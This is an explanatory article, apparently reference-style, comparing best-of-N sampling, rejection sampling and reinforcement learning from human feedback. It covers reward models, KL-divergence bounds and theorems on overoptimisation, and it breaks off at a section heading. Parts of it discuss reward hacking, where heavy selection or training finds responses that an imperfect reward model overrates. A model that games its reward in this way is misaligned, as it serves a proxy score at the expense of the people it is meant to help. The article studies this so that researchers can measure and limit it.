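# Best-of-N sampling and rejection sampling compared with reinforcement learning for aligning language models

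## Two ways to use a reward model

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both use a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score, to get better responses from a language model. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the language model's parameters so that its typical response scores higher. Best-of-N sampling leaves the parameters unchanged. It draws N responses to the same prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, and researchers have continued to compare them since. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes best-of-N as a frequent baseline for RL methods and adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

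The comparison matters because best-of-N does not train the language model. If an RL-trained model behaves better than the model it started from, the comparison can help show how much of the improvement required RL and how much was possible by sampling a few more responses from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score.

### From a pretrained model to a reward model

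A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further on good responses that people have written, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both methods start from the resulting model, called the base policy, which has not yet been optimised against a reward. In RL, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which for a language model are responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

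The reward model learns from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. Nobody writes down a score. Training infers the scores from thousands of such choices, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

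P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 73% that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and equal scores correspond to 50%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding five points to every score would change no prediction, and developers set the zero point by convention. The reward model is normally a language model whose final layer, which produces words, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

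To get more comparisons from each labeler, the InstructGPT team asked for rankings of four to nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The labels are still noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of labelers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, the quantity that a method optimises. The gold reward is the score that represents what people really want. Human judges can supply it, or a larger reward model can take their place, as in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). When a method optimises an imperfect proxy hard enough, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it can happen with both RL and best-of-N.

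### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) repeats a short loop, often for hundreds of steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and generate one or more responses to each with the current policy.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy.
4. Adjust the parameters so that responses that did better than expected become more probable, and those that did worse become less so.

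Writing x for the prompt and y for the response, the quantity that the loop maximises on average is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

where π is the policy in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the responses that π produces, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures in units called nats how far the optimised distribution of responses has moved from the base policy. A response ten times as probable under π as under the base policy contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it holds the responses near those on which the reward model was fit, where its scores deserve most trust. The penalty can be quite light. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to answer questions with a web browser,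 set β to 0.02 and stopped the run of their largest model at about 12 nats, which works out at an average penalty of roughly a quarter of a reward point.

The common algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in all of the OpenAI papers above, trains a separate value network to predict the reward from the prompt and the words so far. The reward minus this prediction is the advantage. PPO raises the probability of words with a positive advantage and lowers that of words with a negative one, but it clips the update. Once a word's probability has changed by more than a set ratio within one round (20% in WebGPT), pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. This keeps a single lucky batch from badly damaging the policy.

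Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but does not use the value network. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward. It subtracts this average from each response's reward and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and the update favours the two that scored 1 over the two that scored 0. A closely related method called RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) lists a typical small RLOO configuration with 64 prompts per step, eight samples per prompt, β at 0.005, and 600 steps, which requires generating and scoring 307,200 responses during training.

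### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the operator draws N independent responses from one model, with enough randomness that they differ, and scores each with the reward model. The operator then returns the highest-scoring response and discards the rest. Nakano and colleagues used N of 4, 16 and 64. Nothing carries over to the next query, so every query requires the computation for the extra samples.

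Only the order of the scores affects which sample best-of-N chooses, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues count this among the method's advantages. In RL, however, scale matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Best-of-N also has very little to tune, which makes it harder to run badly, an advantage in a control.

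Best-of-N sampling uses a selector to choose one of the N samples. A perfect selector would always choose a correct response when there is one, so its accuracy would equal pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, pass@16 is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A practical selector, such as a reward model, can only estimate which responses are correct, so its accuracy falls below pass@N when it scores a wrong answer above the correct ones.

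A method that selects among sampled responses can only return one that the base policy produced. It is therefore limited by coverage, which is how much probability the base policy gives to the responses that a better policy would produce. When coverage is good, a modest N is enough to find a good response. But if the base policy would produce the right response once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will almost never sample it, however good the reward model is.

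### One name for three procedures

Much of the literature calls best-of-N "rejection sampling". Nakano and colleagues use the term, Gao and colleagues list it as a synonym along with "reranking", and the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) puts best-of-N and rejection sampling in a single heading. In statistics, rejection sampling is an older and different procedure, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes the two in a short appendix.

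Textbook rejection sampling uses draws from a distribution p to produce samples from a target distribution q. It requires a constant c such that q(y) never exceeds c · p(y). It draws y from p and accepts it with probability q(y) / (c · p(y)); otherwise it discards y and draws again. Suppose a base policy gives a good answer 20% of the time and a poor one 80%, and the target is 60% good and 40% poor. The largest ratio of target to base is 0.6/0.2, so c is 3. The procedure then accepts every good answer and one in six poor answers. It keeps a third of its draws, and 60% of those are good, matching the target.

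Best-of-N on the same policy has no target distribution fixed in advance. With a selector that recognises the good answer, it returns one 36% of the time at N = 2, 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. It makes exactly N draws, whereas textbook rejection sampling continues until a draw passes. That can take very long, because the ratio c often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* points out. The textbook version works well when the test is simple. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, gives the example of sampling until the output is a valid string in JSON, a data format.

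The remaining procedure is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and Lambert uses the name "rejection sampling" only for this procedure. The developer draws many responses to each training prompt (10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), keeps those with the highest reward, and trains the model to imitate them with the standard supervised loss. The new model then answers each prompt with a single sample.

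The different procedures called rejection sampling are related. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the textbook procedure, with the SFT model as the proposal p and the policy that would be optimal under a KL penalty of strength β as the target q. It accepts every response when β is very large, and only the top-scoring ones as β approaches zero. The teams behind Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 used the name rejection sampling for this selection of top-scoring responses. For mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) derives an acceptance step that amounts to keeping the responses with the correct answer. However, a result about best-of-N may not apply to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or the reverse, because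 best-of-N generates its samples at every query and rejection-sampling fine-tuning generates them once, for training.

### The attribution problem

Suppose a laboratory reports that its RL-trained model has a win rate of 70% against its base policy, meaning that a judge prefers the RL-trained model's response 70% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. This result doesn't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in three ways. The RL-trained model was trained with information from the reward model, with a particular RL algorithm, and with extra compute.

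InstructGPT's best-known result, that labelers preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, reflects even more differences. GPT-3 had received no supervised fine-tuning either, so the figure includes the effect of the human demonstrations. The paper's main measure compares InstructGPT with the SFT model, which removes that effect but leaves the three differences. The other baselines were GPT-3 with and without a helpful prompt, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. None of these baselines used the reward model to choose among several responses to a user.

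Best-of-N sampling from the base policy uses the same reward model without RL or any other policy training, so it shows how much improvement the reward model alone can produce. If best-of-4 matches the RL-trained model, the reward model's information was enough for the gain, and RL made that gain available in a single sample. That may be very valuable commercially, but it doesn't show that RL taught the model something the base policy could not do. If the RL-trained model stays ahead at every practical N, the RL algorithm or the additional training likely explains the difference.

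The control is imperfect. It removes training compute but adds compute at inference, and comparing sixteen attempts with one is arguably unfair. The base policy may also be weaker than necessary. Nakano and colleagues report that tuning their supervised model's number of training epochs and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they first saw between it and RL. Some of the reward model's information can also leak into the base policy, as when the InstructGPT team chose its final SFT model by reward-model score.

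A fair comparison therefore has to hold something equal, and there are four candidates:

- At equal KL divergence, both optimised policies lie at the same distance from the base policy, which for best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats.
- At equal samples per query, both models generate the same number of responses to each request, so that one sample faces one sample, or best-of-16 faces best-of-16.
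- At equal total compute over a deployment, the cost of training plus the cost of every query served comes to the same sum for both.
- At equal samples used in training, both methods generate and score the same number of responses before deployment, which suits a comparison of RL with rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Whether RL beats best-of-N can depend on which quantity is held fixed, so a claim that either method is better is incomplete without that quantity. Two numbers help compare the methods. The exchange rate is the smallest N at which best-of-N from the base policy does as well as one sample from the RL-trained model. The break-even number is the number of served queries after which the extra compute best-of-N uses on each query adds up to more than the one-off compute used for RL training.

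### Estimating the curve from one pool of samples

Finding an exchange rate requires the expected gold reward of best-of-N at many values of N. The standard way to estimate it comes from an appendix by Nakano and colleagues. It draws one pool of M responses to a prompt, takes the response with the highest proxy score from every subset of size N, and averages the gold scores of those responses. A more obvious method is to draw N new responses, record the gold score of the one with the highest proxy score, and repeat this many times for each N. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this very wasteful, since the responses drawn for one N are not reused for another.

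Take a pool of four responses and N = 2. The scores are invented for the purpose.

| Response | Proxy score (picks) | Gold score (reported) | Pairs in which it has the top proxy score | Weight at N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | none | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | AB | 1/6 |
| C | 7 | 8 | AC, BC | 2/6 |
| D | 9 | 4 | AD, BD, CD | 3/6 |

The four responses form six pairs, so the best-of-2 estimate of the gold score is (1 × 5 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 4) / 6 = 5.5. The same responses give estimates of 5 at N = 1 (the plain average), 5 at N = 3, and 4 at N = 4, where D always wins. Meanwhile, the winner's average proxy score rises from 5.75 at N = 1 to 7.67, 8.5 and 9. This is a small example of overoptimisation, caused by one response that the proxy overrates. Selecting by the gold score itself would have given 6.33 at N = 2.

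Sorting the pool once by proxy score, from lowest to highest, makes it possible to compute each response's weight without listing the subsets. The response at rank i has the highest score in a subset exactly when the subset contains it and the other N − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) counts the ways of choosing b items from a. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* applies this formula to pools of 256 responses, each of which has about 10^25 subsets at N = 16.

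The estimate is unbiased because any N of the M independent draws are themselves a fair sample of N draws, so each subset's winner has the right expected gold score, and so does the average. The estimate can still be imprecise because the subsets overlap heavily. When N equals M there is only one subset, so the estimate at the largest N can depend on a single response per prompt. Using a pool much larger than the largest N of interest avoids this problem, as does averaging over many prompts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses 8,192 responses per prompt.

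Getting a gold score for every response in the pool takes the most resources. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that new proxies can then be tested on the same pool without more gold labels. Collecting human labels for whole pools is usually impractical. Nakano and colleagues instead reported the score of a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. It predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, though they expected it to become too optimistic at large N.

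The score used to pick a response must be separate from the score that is reported. If a judge scores the same response slightly differently each time, the score used for selection will overstate the winner's quality, because selection favours lucky scores. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) points out that the highest observed score can rise with N even when all the candidates are equally good. When each candidate has several scores, an unbiased estimate requires leaving at least one of them out of selection. With four scores, for instance, three can be used to pick the winner and the fourth can go into the reported average.

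## What mathematics says at equal KL divergence

Researchers can mathematically compare best-of-N with the best policy that any training method could produce at the same KL divergence. If the reward model is right, a few lines of calculus show that best-of-N is very hard to beat. Researchers can only prove bounds when the reward model is wrong, and two recent papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N because they measure the reward model's errors and the policy's success differently.

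### How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

For a given prompt, a response's reward quantile U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. A response with U = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the base policy's responses. If no two responses receive the same reward and each response is rare, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under the base policy, whatever the scale or shape of the reward distribution.

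Best-of-N returns the sample with the highest U. All N samples fall below a value u with probability u^N, so the winner's U has density N · u^(N−1), where the base policy's density is 1 everywhere. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of each response by

π_N(y|x) / π_base(y|x) = N · U^(N−1)

At N = 16, best-of-N sampling makes the very best responses 16 times as probable and a median response about 2,000 times less probable. Only responses above about the 83rd percentile become more probable.

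The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-N returns, or log N + (N − 1) · E[log U]. Under the density N · u^(N−1), the average of log U is −1/N. This gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence depends only on N, not on the prompt, the language model or the reward model, so anyone can calculate it before drawing a sample. The win rate against the base policy, as judged by the same reward model, also depends only on N. If best-of-N draws N samples and the base policy draws one, each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1).

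| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate under the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

For large N, the KL divergence is about log N − 1, so best-of-N needs about e^(D+1) samples to reach D nats, and each further nat multiplies that number by about 2.7. Best-of-N would need some 440,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence as the WebGPT run that Nakano and colleagues stopped at about 12 nats, and more than 1.3 billion to reach 20 nats.

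These figures measure how far a policy has moved from the original model, so two policies with equal KL divergence need not earn equal reward. An RL-trained policy at 20 nats could be no better than best-of-16 if most of its KL divergence came from changes that don't increase the reward, and experiments do find that RL uses more KL than best-of-N for the same reward. The conversion does show that best-of-N can be compared with RL at equal KL only up to about 5 or 6 nats, because higher values require so many samples that best-of-N is rarely practical.

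### When the formula is too high

Earlier papers, including those by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, treated log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half, where the reward model prefers one of them. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the preferred output almost every time. Its KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because it can at most double the preferred output's probability. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N. The win rate against the base policy cannot exceed 75%, because half of the base policy's samples are also the preferred output, and a tie counts as half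 a win.

The size of the gap depends on how probable single responses are. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats at N = 16 but about 2 nats at N = 1,000. Let ε be the base policy's probability of giving the highest-reward response. Once N · ε is well above 1, the gap grows roughly as log(N · ε). Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, and found that the formula was already loose at about 20 samples on prompts with little room for variety, such as a question about the capital of France. For an essay or a long chat response, where any exact wording is extremely improbable, the formula is accurate at ordinary N.

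Ties between different responses have a similar effect, even when each response is rare. If the earlier model, which solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, is paired with a perfect selector that chooses at random among correct samples, best-of-N approaches returning a correct answer every time as N grows. Each correct answer becomes at most ten times as probable as before, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats. The exact values are 1.42 nats at N = 16 and 2.29 at N = 64, compared with 1.84 and 3.17 from the formula. The formula is therefore least reliable for tasks with right and wrong answers.

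The formula overstates how far best-of-N moves from the base policy in KL divergence, so the true curve of reward against KL is at least as good as one plotted with the formula. Any distortion this caused in published comparisons favoured RL.

Beirami and colleagues also propose a KL estimator for cases where the difference matters. It uses the base policy's probability of producing the response that best-of-N returned. For improbable responses it agrees with the formula, and for a response so probable that N samples would almost surely include it, it approaches the logarithm of one over that probability. In their tests, it was close to the true KL. They conjecture, without proof, that its average never falls below the true KL, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials support this.

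### The policy that RL aims at

The objective of RL with a KL penalty, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution, which practical algorithms try to approach:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals

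β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The log Z term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. It also has the highest average reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the base. Lowering β from a large value towards zero therefore traces the whole frontier, which is the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence.

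Nobody can compute π* exactly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. PPO and GRPO adjust the model's parameters toward π*, and developers stop training when they run out of time or budget. The frontier is still useful because it limits the reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. If best-of-N lies near it, no RL algorithm can score much higher on the reward model at equal KL.

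### How close best-of-N comes

The optimum multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward, and best-of-N multiplies it by a power of its quantile. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared the two when the aim is a high win rate against the base policy. A response's chance of beating a random base response is its quantile U, so maximising the win rate is the same problem as before with U in place of the reward. The optimal policy multiplies probabilities by e^(cU), up to a constant, and a larger c takes it further from the base. Its win rate and KL divergence are

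win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c · (win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c)

Best-of-16 wins 16/17 of the time at a KL divergence of 1.835 nats. The optimal policy reaches the same win rate with c = 17 at 1.833 nats, which is 0.002 less. The gap in win rate at equal KL divergence is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy would win 67.6%. At N = 4, the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%. The two policies perform similarly because the best-of-N factor U^(N−1) equals e^((N−1) log U), and log U is nearly U − 1 when U is close to 1. Most winning responses have U close to 1, so for them best-of-N is nearly the same exponential as the optimum.

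This limits what a comparison at equal KL can show in favour of RL. At 1.84 nats, no policy can have a reward-model win rate above about 94.13%, and best-of-16 already has 94.12%. If a paper reported an RL-trained policy at 97% and 1.84 nats, the likely explanation would be a mistake in measuring KL. An RL-trained policy can still have a clear lead at equal KL when people judge the responses, but that lead must have a cause other than better optimisation of the reward model's ranking.

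However, RL usually maximises the average reward, and best-of-N falls further short of the optimum on that measure. Suppose the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. Multiplying this distribution by e^(r/β) shifts it upwards without changing its spread, and a shift of s points produces a KL divergence of s²/2 nats. At best-of-16's 1.835 nats, the optimum therefore raises the average reward by 1.92 points. Best-of-16 raises it by 1.77, which the optimum could do with 1.56 nats. Part of best-of-16's KL divergence comes from narrowing the spread of rewards, as its winners vary only a little over half as much as ordinary samples.

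The same uniformity raises best-of-N's win rate. Best-of-16 wins 94% of comparisons with the base policy, while the policy that gains 1.92 points wins about 91%. At the same KL, each policy leads on one measure, so which one is optimal depends on the measure. Best-of-N's shortfall in average reward, as a share of the reward-optimal policy's gain, shrinks slowly as N grows, from about 8% at N = 16 to 7% at N = 64 (2.34 points against 2.52) and 6% at N = 1,000 (3.24 against 3.44).

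The gap between best-of-N and the KL-regularised optimum widens when the spread of rewards differs between prompts. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 point on one prompt and 3 points on another. Best-of-16 moves 1.84 nats from the reference model on both, because its distance depends only on N, and gains 3.5 points on average. The KL-regularised optimum with the same average distance moves 0.37 nats on the first prompt and 3.30 nats on the second, and gains 4.3 points on average. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a larger spread means clearer predicted preferences, so moving further on the second prompt makes sense if those predictions are right. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect an advantage for RL at equal average KL, though an operator using best-of-N could recover part of it with a larger N on prompts with a wide spread of rewards.

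Best-of-N also does worse when a few responses are far better than all others. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) contains an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Optimum at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| Slightly better | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Excellent | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |

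Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42 nats from the original model and raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.239. The optimal policy at the same KL divergence reaches 0.318. Best-of-4 uses only the order of the rewards, so it shifts a lot of probability to the slightly better response, which is often the best of the four samples but earns little reward. The two methods give nearly the same result only at about N = 50, when the samples almost always include the excellent response.

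The remedy in that paper, soft best-of-N, draws N samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the sample's reward and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and with a very large λ it returns a random sample. At a fixed λ, its output approaches the KL-regularised optimum with β = λ as N grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from that optimum to the method's output is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. With λ = 0.5 and 16 samples, this bound is 0.09 nats. With λ = 0.1, the same bound requires tens of thousands of samples, so the method can replace RL only when the desired shift from the original model is mild.

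KL divergence from the base policy also limits how much reward any policy can gain. For normally distributed rewards, the optimal policy's gain is the standard deviation times the square root of twice the KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. When rewards lie within a fixed range, no policy can gain more than that range times the square root of half the KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives this bound from a standard inequality. At 1.84 nats the bound allows a gain of 96% of the range, which rules out very little. It is more informative near the base policy, where the 0.19 nats of best-of-2 limit the gain to 31% of the range.

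### What KL divergence can miss

Comparing methods at equal KL makes sense if KL measures how much each method has changed the model's behaviour apart from the reward. Gui and colleagues doubt that it measures this well. Many different policies can have the same KL divergence, and they can differ in ways a reader would notice at once.

Gui and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on dialogue and summarisation, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. Two of the training methods, DPO and IPO, learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without RL. When these methods reached about the same win rate as a model trained to imitate best-of-N, their average responses were nearly twice as long. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect the large differences in length, which shows a weakness of KL as a measure. The experiment did not include PPO or another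 RL algorithm, so it does not show how much this weakness affects RL.

The KL of a trained policy is also hard to measure, whereas for best-of-N the formula gives an upper bound without any measurement. The trained policy's KL has to be estimated from a limited number of responses, and the space of possible texts is very large. If training also penalises the estimate, it can change the policy in ways the estimate misses. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it never uses a measured KL. A comparison of the two methods at equal KL is more convincing if it also reports response length and any other side effects that matter for the product.

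### When the reward model is wrong

Best-of-N is near-optimal only for the proxy reward. Even if a reward model ranks most responses correctly, a method that searches for the highest score can still select a bad one. Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one kind of bad response, which it places above everything else, and suppose the base policy produces such a response once in 1,000 samples. The chance of returning one is 1.6% for best-of-16, 6.2% for best-of-64, and 63% for best-of-1,000. The same reward model would look excellent when tested on ordinary samples from the base policy.

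In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) turned this concern into theorems. They describe a problem by two numbers. The reward model's error ε is the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward on responses from the base policy. The coverage number C compares the base policy with a better policy one would like to match. It is the probability of a response under the better policy divided by its probability under the base policy, averaged over the better policy's responses. If the better policy gives only correct answers and the base policy is correct 10% of the time, C is 10. The aim is to minimize regret, which is the better policy's average true reward minus that of the method in use.

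Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm, however much compute it uses, has regret of at least ε√C/4 in some cases consistent with the given ε and C. This limit also applies to RL against the same fixed reward model, because RL training provides no extra information about the true reward.

For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the regret, apart from constants and logarithms, by

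C/N + ε√N

C/N falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. A larger sample is also more likely to include a response that the reward model overrates, so ε√N rises. The square root reflects the worst case, in which the reward model is wrong only about the top 1/N of responses, the ones that best-of-N tends to return. A root-mean-square error of ε over all responses then allows an error as large as ε√N on those few. With ε = 0.03, this is 0.24 at N = 64 and 0.95, nearly the whole range of the reward, at N = 1,000.

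Choosing N to balance the two effects gives a regret that scales with ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal regret scales with ε. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 gives a regret of about 0.046, compared with an ideal of 0.01. The gap arises because N sets how hard the operator searches for a good response, and limiting N is also the only protection against responses for which the reward model is unreliable.

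Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives these jobs to separate parameters. In place of the KL divergence, it penalises the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in probability ratios and so punishes very large increases more severely. The policy that results multiplies each base probability by

max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ(x)) / β)

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ(x) is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above the threshold, the weight rises in a straight line with the reward, whereas KL regularisation makes it rise exponentially. One overrated response can therefore attract only a limited amount of probability. The algorithm draws N responses to estimate the threshold, then uses these weights in textbook rejection sampling. With the right β it achieves the ideal dependence on ε, and at any fixed β its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.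 The right β depends on C and ε, however, and in practice nobody knows either of them for a given prompt.

Huang and colleagues cite their earlier result that the KL-regularised optimum, the policy RLHF aims for, can also miss the ideal guarantee at every choice of β. Their criticism of best-of-N therefore does not support replacing it with standard RLHF.

Best-of-N did rather better in the experiments than in the worst case. The experiments used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the base policy, with N fixed at 8,192 for every task and the best β found for InferenceTimePessimism. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model was 5.6% less accurate than the base policy, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%. Many of the differences were within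 statistical error. Fixing N at such a large value tested resistance to overoptimisation, and best-of-N could have done better with a tuned N.

Huang and colleagues explain the good results by considering answers that are simply right or wrong. If the better policy picks evenly among the correct answers, it raises the probability of each by the same factor, so the average ratio C equals the largest ratio. They prove that when the largest ratio is bounded, well-tuned best-of-N matches the ideal rate up to a logarithm. The general result is worse because a better policy may make a few responses far more likely while its average ratio stays moderate.

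Randomising the choice is another possible protection. Aminian and colleagues study soft best-of-N with a wrong reward model and report that the smoothing reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. Their measure of error depends on the temperature. It is the mean squared error on base responses when selection is close to random, and it becomes the square of the largest error on any response as the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The average error is therefore a worse guide to the result when a method selects harder, as in the example of the one bad response in 1,000.

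### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Block is also an author of the earlier paper. The new paper changes the earlier one's assumptions to fit how developers train and test reward models for open-ended tasks, where people supply comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the response best-of-N selects.

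Sriraman and Block therefore measure the reward model by its pairwise error, the chance that it orders two base-policy responses differently from the true reward. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. They measure success by the true win rate against the base policy. They measure coverage by E(M), the amount of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the base policy's. For the policy that makes every correct answer ten times as probable, E(M) is zero once M reaches 10.

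With pairwise error e, they show that best-of-N's shortfall in win rate is at most about

N · e · log(1/e) + E(N / log(1/e))

up to a constant. They also prove that every method that works by sampling and scoring has cases in which its shortfall is at least about the smallest value of M · e + E(M) over all M. Apart from the logarithm, the two expressions match, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any such method can be.

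| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's error | Mean squared difference from the true reward | Chance of ordering a pair wrongly |
| Measure of success | Average true reward | True win rate against the base policy |
| Distance to the better policy | Average probability ratio | Probability in excess of M times the base |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Falls short of the ideal in general | Optimal up to a logarithm |
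| Best-of-N when N is very large | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

The theorems do not contradict each other, as Sriraman and Block note. The cases where best-of-N does badly in the earlier paper involve rare responses whose true reward is very high. Missing them lowers average reward a lot but barely lowers win rate, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. Either pairwise error or squared error can also be small while the other is large. A reward model that multiplies every true reward by ten makes no pairwise errors but has a huge squared error. One that adds a little noise to the rewards of many nearly equal responses has a tiny squared error but gets many pairs wrong. A small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average reward.

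Which result applies depends on whether the developer cares about win rate or average reward. Win rate is a natural measure for a chat assistant that people compare with its predecessor. It is a poor measure where a rare response can do serious harm, because a dangerous answer and a clumsy one each count as one loss. Average reward would reflect the difference if someone could quantify it.

The papers agree that overoptimisation remains a problem. In Sriraman and Block's bound, N multiplies the pairwise error, so a large enough N makes the guarantee useless. Their remedy, which is simpler than the chi-squared method, is to draw N samples and return one at random from the top 1/M by reward-model score. With M fixed, drawing more samples only makes the cut-off more precise. M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where performance does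 not have to hold up as N grows.

With unlimited samples, this remedy amounts to restricting the base policy to responses above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues analysed the same policy as "rewind-and-repeat", which means drawing responses until one passes. Accepting the top 2/17 of responses gives a reward-model win rate of 16/17, the same as best-of-16. It takes an average of 8.5 draws instead of 16, but the KL divergence is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84. Although both methods sample from the same base policy, which one has the higher win rate depends on whether they are compared at equal KL divergence or at an equal average number of draws.

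### Applying the bounds to an RL run

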